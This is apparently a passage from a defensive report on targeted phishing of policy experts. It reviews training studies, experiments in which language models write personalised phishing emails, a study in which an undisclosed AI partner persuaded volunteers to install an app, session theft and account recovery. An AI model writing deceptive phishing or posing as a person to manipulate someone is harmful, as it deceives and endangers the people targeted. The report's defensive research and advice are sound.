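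In *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues examined the records of 19,341 university employees who received simulated phishing emails between 2016 and 2020. They estimated that clicking a link and seeing the training page raised a person's chance of clicking the next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suspect that a mistake without consequences makes some people bolder. Pages that urged staff to report suspicious emails largely removed the effect.

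*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a more favourable result, a 52% fall in susceptibility within six to eight months at an organisation with more than 1,300 employees. The study acknowledges that it could not fully rule out other explanations. Click rates at UC San Diego Health ranged from 1.8% to 30.8% depending on the email, so a fall over time could simply mean that the later emails were less tempting.

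A small improvement also does little for a group of colleagues when one stolen account is enough. Suppose nine experts, the most that "fewer than 10" allows, each have a 10% chance of clicking. The chance that at least one of them clicks is

1 − 0.9⁹ = 0.61, or 61%.

If training lowers each expert's chance of being fooled to 8.3%, the chance that at least one of the nine is fooled is 1 − 0.917⁹, or 54%. This assumes the experts decide independently, so it leaves out the benefit of warning one another.

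### Emails written for one person

Most emails in the training studies went to whole workforces, whereas TA419 wrote to a few people about a subject chosen to interest them. Several experiments have tested personalised emails, mainly to find out whether AI can write them.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial with 101 participants in four groups. Of those sent ordinary phishing emails, 12% clicked, compared with 54% of those sent emails from an automated AI system and 54% of those sent an email by human experts. The experts' email offered a research collaboration with a scholar at a top university. That offer resembles TA419's invitations, but the participants had signed up to receive what they thought was targeted marketing, so they were expecting messages from strangers.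 The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same click rates.

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on 7,741 employees of a German university. They used AI models to search for public information about people and write to them under suitable false identities, such as a conference organiser or a possible research partner. A security researcher wrote another 100 emails by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each.

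| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, written by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Personalised, written by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by hand | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

(Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the personalised AI emails, which is the share of emails sent rather than delivered.)

The personalised emails written by hand most closely match TA419's approach. Only 99 people received them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 34%. The university had warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably made them more careful than the people TA419 emailed while posing as Lynne Parker.

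The benefit of AI personalisation is smaller than it appears in the table. Only people with public information online received personalised emails, while most of the generic emails went to people without any. When the researchers sent generic emails to small groups of people who had public information, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked.

People with the most public information about them were the least likely to fall for the AI emails. About 6% of them clicked, compared with about 12% of those with less. This should not reassure policy experts much, even though they have long public records, because Czybik and colleagues found that their models wrote vaguer emails when given more material. The researchers used small models that ran on their own hardware and were far weaker than the best models of late 2026. A human writer who knows the field would not become vaguer with more material.

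The university's commercial email filter flagged only one of 3,949 messages, even though they contained links. That supports the view that filters would struggle to catch a polite invitation.

In a survey reported in *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers AI-written phishing emails with four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. With each extra level, the odds that a participant said they would click rose by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest (1.28³ = 2.1). Wrong or vague details made participants suspicious. The participants knew that every email was fake, so their answers indicate what seems plausible but can't predict what they would do at work.

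As the emails became more detailed, participants who wouldn't click became less likely to report them and more likely to delete them. If experts behave the same way, a security company is least likely to hear about the most detailed invitations.

### From a click to a stolen account

Nearly all these experiments tested whether a person clicked on a single email. TA419 needed its targets to answer an invitation, open a link in a later message and then complete a login, and some people would drop out at each step. In the university records that Hydari and colleagues studied, staff clicked on 12.5% of the simulated emails but entered login details in only 3.0% of cases where the campaign tested for it. Click rates therefore probably overstate how many accounts an attacker would capture with a single email.

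The slow exchange could help the attackers, because people who have already accepted an invitation might be more likely to click a malicious link than people who receive one in a first email. None of the phishing trials measured this.

The closest evidence comes from research on romance scams. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), volunteers texted with two partners for a week without being told that one was an AI system. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished the study, ten (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human.

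Volunteers who had agreed to make friends are a poor stand-in for experts answering professional email. The researchers also didn't test the same request on the first day, so the result doesn't show how much the week of conversation added. It does suggest that AI can keep up a false identity for several days. If so, a group like TA419 could correspond with more targets without hiring more writers.

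### Checking through another channel

None of these trials tested Proofpoint's advice to individuals, so its support comes from single cases. Alex Engler discovered the false Parker by asking other people in his field. A reply to the suspicious email would have gone to the impostor.

Replying to a familiar address to check whether an email is real can fail if hackers control the account. ITPro's *Microsoft warns of rising AitM phishing attacks on energy sector* describes a campaign against energy companies that Microsoft investigated. Hackers sent phishing emails from hijacked accounts, and when recipients wrote back to ask whether a message was real, the hackers answered and then deleted the exchange. Microsoft thinks the hackers may have falsely confirmed that the email was genuine.

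A phone call is a good check on a message only if the recipient of the message makes the call, using a number from an independent source. Help Net Security's *Attackers call employees’ personal phones to break into Microsoft 365 accounts* describes hackers who rang staff while posing as their company's IT department. An expert who received one of TA419's invitations could have contacted Parker through a mutual acquaintance or rung the Senate committee's office.

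This advice only works if people remember it when nothing seems wrong. Experts receive many genuine invitations and are unlikely to investigate them all. A more realistic habit is to check before opening a shared document or logging in at a new contact's request. That would have protected the account in TA419's attack, though it wouldn't stop someone from giving away information in an earlier reply.

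### What Huntress found about stolen sessions

Once hackers have a session, an employer can only try to stop them from using it. The security company Huntress tracked an attacker who used such sessions on a large scale between 14 July and 22 September 2026. Help Net Security's *Microsoft 365 accounts compromised at 79 organizations, no passwords needed* reports 497 successful sign-ins at 79 organisations and more than 200,000 failed attempts. Some of the sessions came from fake login pages that, like TA419's, relayed victims' entries to Microsoft. Nothing connects this attacker with TA419.

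In one case the attacker was using a stolen session 12 minutes after the victim reached the MFA prompt, and in another after four minutes. An employer that relies on someone noticing the theft would usually be too late.

On 11 September the attacker switched to a new internet address and began reusing sessions automatically. Over four days this produced hundreds of successful sign-ins at nearly 30 organisations. Microsoft's systems also blocked the address 1,052 times, all at four organisations whose conditional access policies refused the sign-ins.

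These figures show that access policies can stop a stolen session, but not how often they do. The 1,052 blocks are individual attempts, and an automated program can try the same account many times. Nobody has reported how many of the other organisations had similar policies, or whether the attacker also got into some accounts at the four. The 200,000 failures don't measure how well any defence worked, since many of the sessions may have expired.

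### How access policies can fail at login and work later

Infosecurity Magazine reported that victims of TA419's page pass conditional access checks. This seems to conflict with what Huntress saw because employers can set different rules, and Microsoft can apply them again after the login.

A rule that only requires MFA doesn't stop the relay or later use of the session, which records that the victim completed MFA. A rule that also requires an approved location can stop the hackers if they use the session from anywhere else. A rule that admits only computers managed by the employer is stronger, because the hackers don't have such a computer wherever they are. It should also block the relay during login.

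Location rules can fail if the relay's server is in a permitted country, because the login and later use of the session from that server can both pass. Blocking individual addresses helps even less. The attacker Huntress followed used six addresses in one range, and the researchers said blocking any one of them would have stopped at most one phase of the campaign.

Many employers have access policies that don't work as intended. Huntress' *No (Bad) CAP* describes another campaign, in which an attacker made more than 81 million login attempts over two weeks in June and compromised at least 78 accounts. Many of the affected organisations had policies that didn't cover the attacker's technique. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Huntress as advising businesses to "unconditionally" require MFA, or block access, for all users, all cloud apps and all types of software. This closes the exceptions attackers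 look for. A stolen session that has already passed MFA can still meet the requirement, so an employer worried about a group like TA419 also needs a rule about devices or locations.

Stricter rules cause trouble for legitimate users. Huntress' *Twist the Nozzle on Password Spraying* reports that dozens of participants in an online discussion complained that they couldn't tune their policies without regularly locking people out.

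### Recovering from a stolen session

Changing the password stops hackers from using the old one, but they may have other ways to stay in the account.

| What the hackers may have | An example | What the employer should do |
|---|---|---|
| An open session | Storm-2755's stolen sessions showed activity about every 30 minutes until defenders revoked them, Microsoft found | Revoke every session |
| Their own MFA method | At 19 organisations, the attacker replaced the victim's methods within three hours of the first sign-in, according to Help Net Security | Delete unfamiliar methods and restore the user's own |
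| A registered device | Huntress found at least 48 fake computers in victims' Microsoft directories | Delete unfamiliar devices |
| Hidden inbox rules | The attacker's rules deleted incoming mail or moved it to folders that few people open | Remove the rules and check those folders |

The order matters. It is safer to block the account first and reopen it only after removing everything the hackers added.

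Waiting for a stolen session to expire is a poor alternative. In the Storm-2755 case, stolen sessions lasted about 30 days unless the hackers acted to maintain them. Microsoft has seen other intruders copy files and emails at just under 1,000 an hour, apparently to avoid setting off alarms. At that rate, they could copy a 20,000-message mailbox in less than a day.

The employer cannot retrieve those copies, so it should tell the people who wrote to the victim what the hackers may have read, using a different account. In the attack on energy companies, the hackers used one hijacked mailbox to send more than 600 phishing emails to the victim's contacts and mailing lists.

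### How strong the case for passkeys is

The main evidence for passkeys is their design, which stops the browser from using one on the wrong website. None of the trials described here gave staff passkeys and compared how many lost their accounts, so they can't confirm the size of the benefit.

Most of the trials would have missed the benefit of passkeys anyway, because they counted clicks. Someone with a passkey could accept TA419's invitation, open the link and try to log in without losing the account, but this would count as a failure in a trial like the one at UC San Diego Health. A proper test would compare account takeovers among people with passkeys and people with one-time codes. It would need very many accounts, because successful targeted attacks are rare.

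Ho and colleagues concluded that technical measures would probably be a better investment than training. They recommended hardware-based MFA, such as physical security keys, and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site. They based this recommendation on how the tools work and acknowledged that both can be awkward to use.

Criminals' behaviour offers some indirect evidence that passkeys are hard to relay. The BigBear phishing service blocks passkeys on its fake pages, which its makers would have little reason to do if they could relay them. Help Net Security reports that hackers who phone staff about "updating" a passkey usually use the story to lead them to a relay page or get them to approve a login with a device code, rather than to register a passkey.

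Device code phishing seriously limits the protection passkeys offer, because it doesn't need a fake login page. Huntress' *Microsoft 365 Device Code Phishing is Still Evolving* (2026) reports a notable increase in these attacks that year. In March, Microsoft, Europol and others seized more than 300 domains belonging to the Tycoon 2FA service. Elastic says the service's operators adapted within weeks, and by late April some campaigns were combining its methods with device codes. Attackers will probably use device codes more as more employers adopt passkeys.

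The other main limit is that users can still fall back on a password and code. Employers can remove that fallback, and Microsoft recommends using conditional access to require a phishing-resistant login method.

### What a small think tank or a single expert can do

A think tank with 20 employees may have no full-time security staff, but it could still introduce passkeys in stages, starting with administrators, whose accounts can change everyone else's settings, and then the analysts who often hear from strangers. Each person needs a second passkey or security key in case they lose the first. Otherwise the organisation will be tempted to keep passwords as a backup, which would restore the weakness that passkeys were meant to remove.

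Blocking device-code logins should cause little disruption in an office that doesn't use them. Restricting access to managed computers is harder, particularly if visiting fellows work on their own laptops. The think tank could apply that rule first to administrators and to shared folders of unpublished work. It may need an outside IT company to set this up. It should ask the company to test the rules with an ordinary login from an unapproved computer, because many of Huntress' customers had gaps in their policies.

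No employer sets access rules for a personal account or notices a strange login, but the hackers who tried to phish OpenAI's staff in 2024 wrote to personal addresses as well as work ones. An expert can add a passkey to a personal account, turn off weaker login methods if the provider allows it, and keep work email out of the account.

A password manager is a useful second choice for accounts that don't support passkeys. On TA419's page, it should have offered no password because the domain wasn't Microsoft's, whatever the fake address bar showed. Users lose that protection if they copy the password in by hand, so a missing suggestion on a familiar login page is a good reason to stop and check the site.

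Czybik and colleagues also recommend publishing fewer personal details. Policy experts can do this only up to a point, because they need journalists, officials and other researchers to know what they work on. They could leave out details that serve no public purpose, such as lists of current private projects, but TA419 needed little more than a person's field of expertise to write a tempting invitation.
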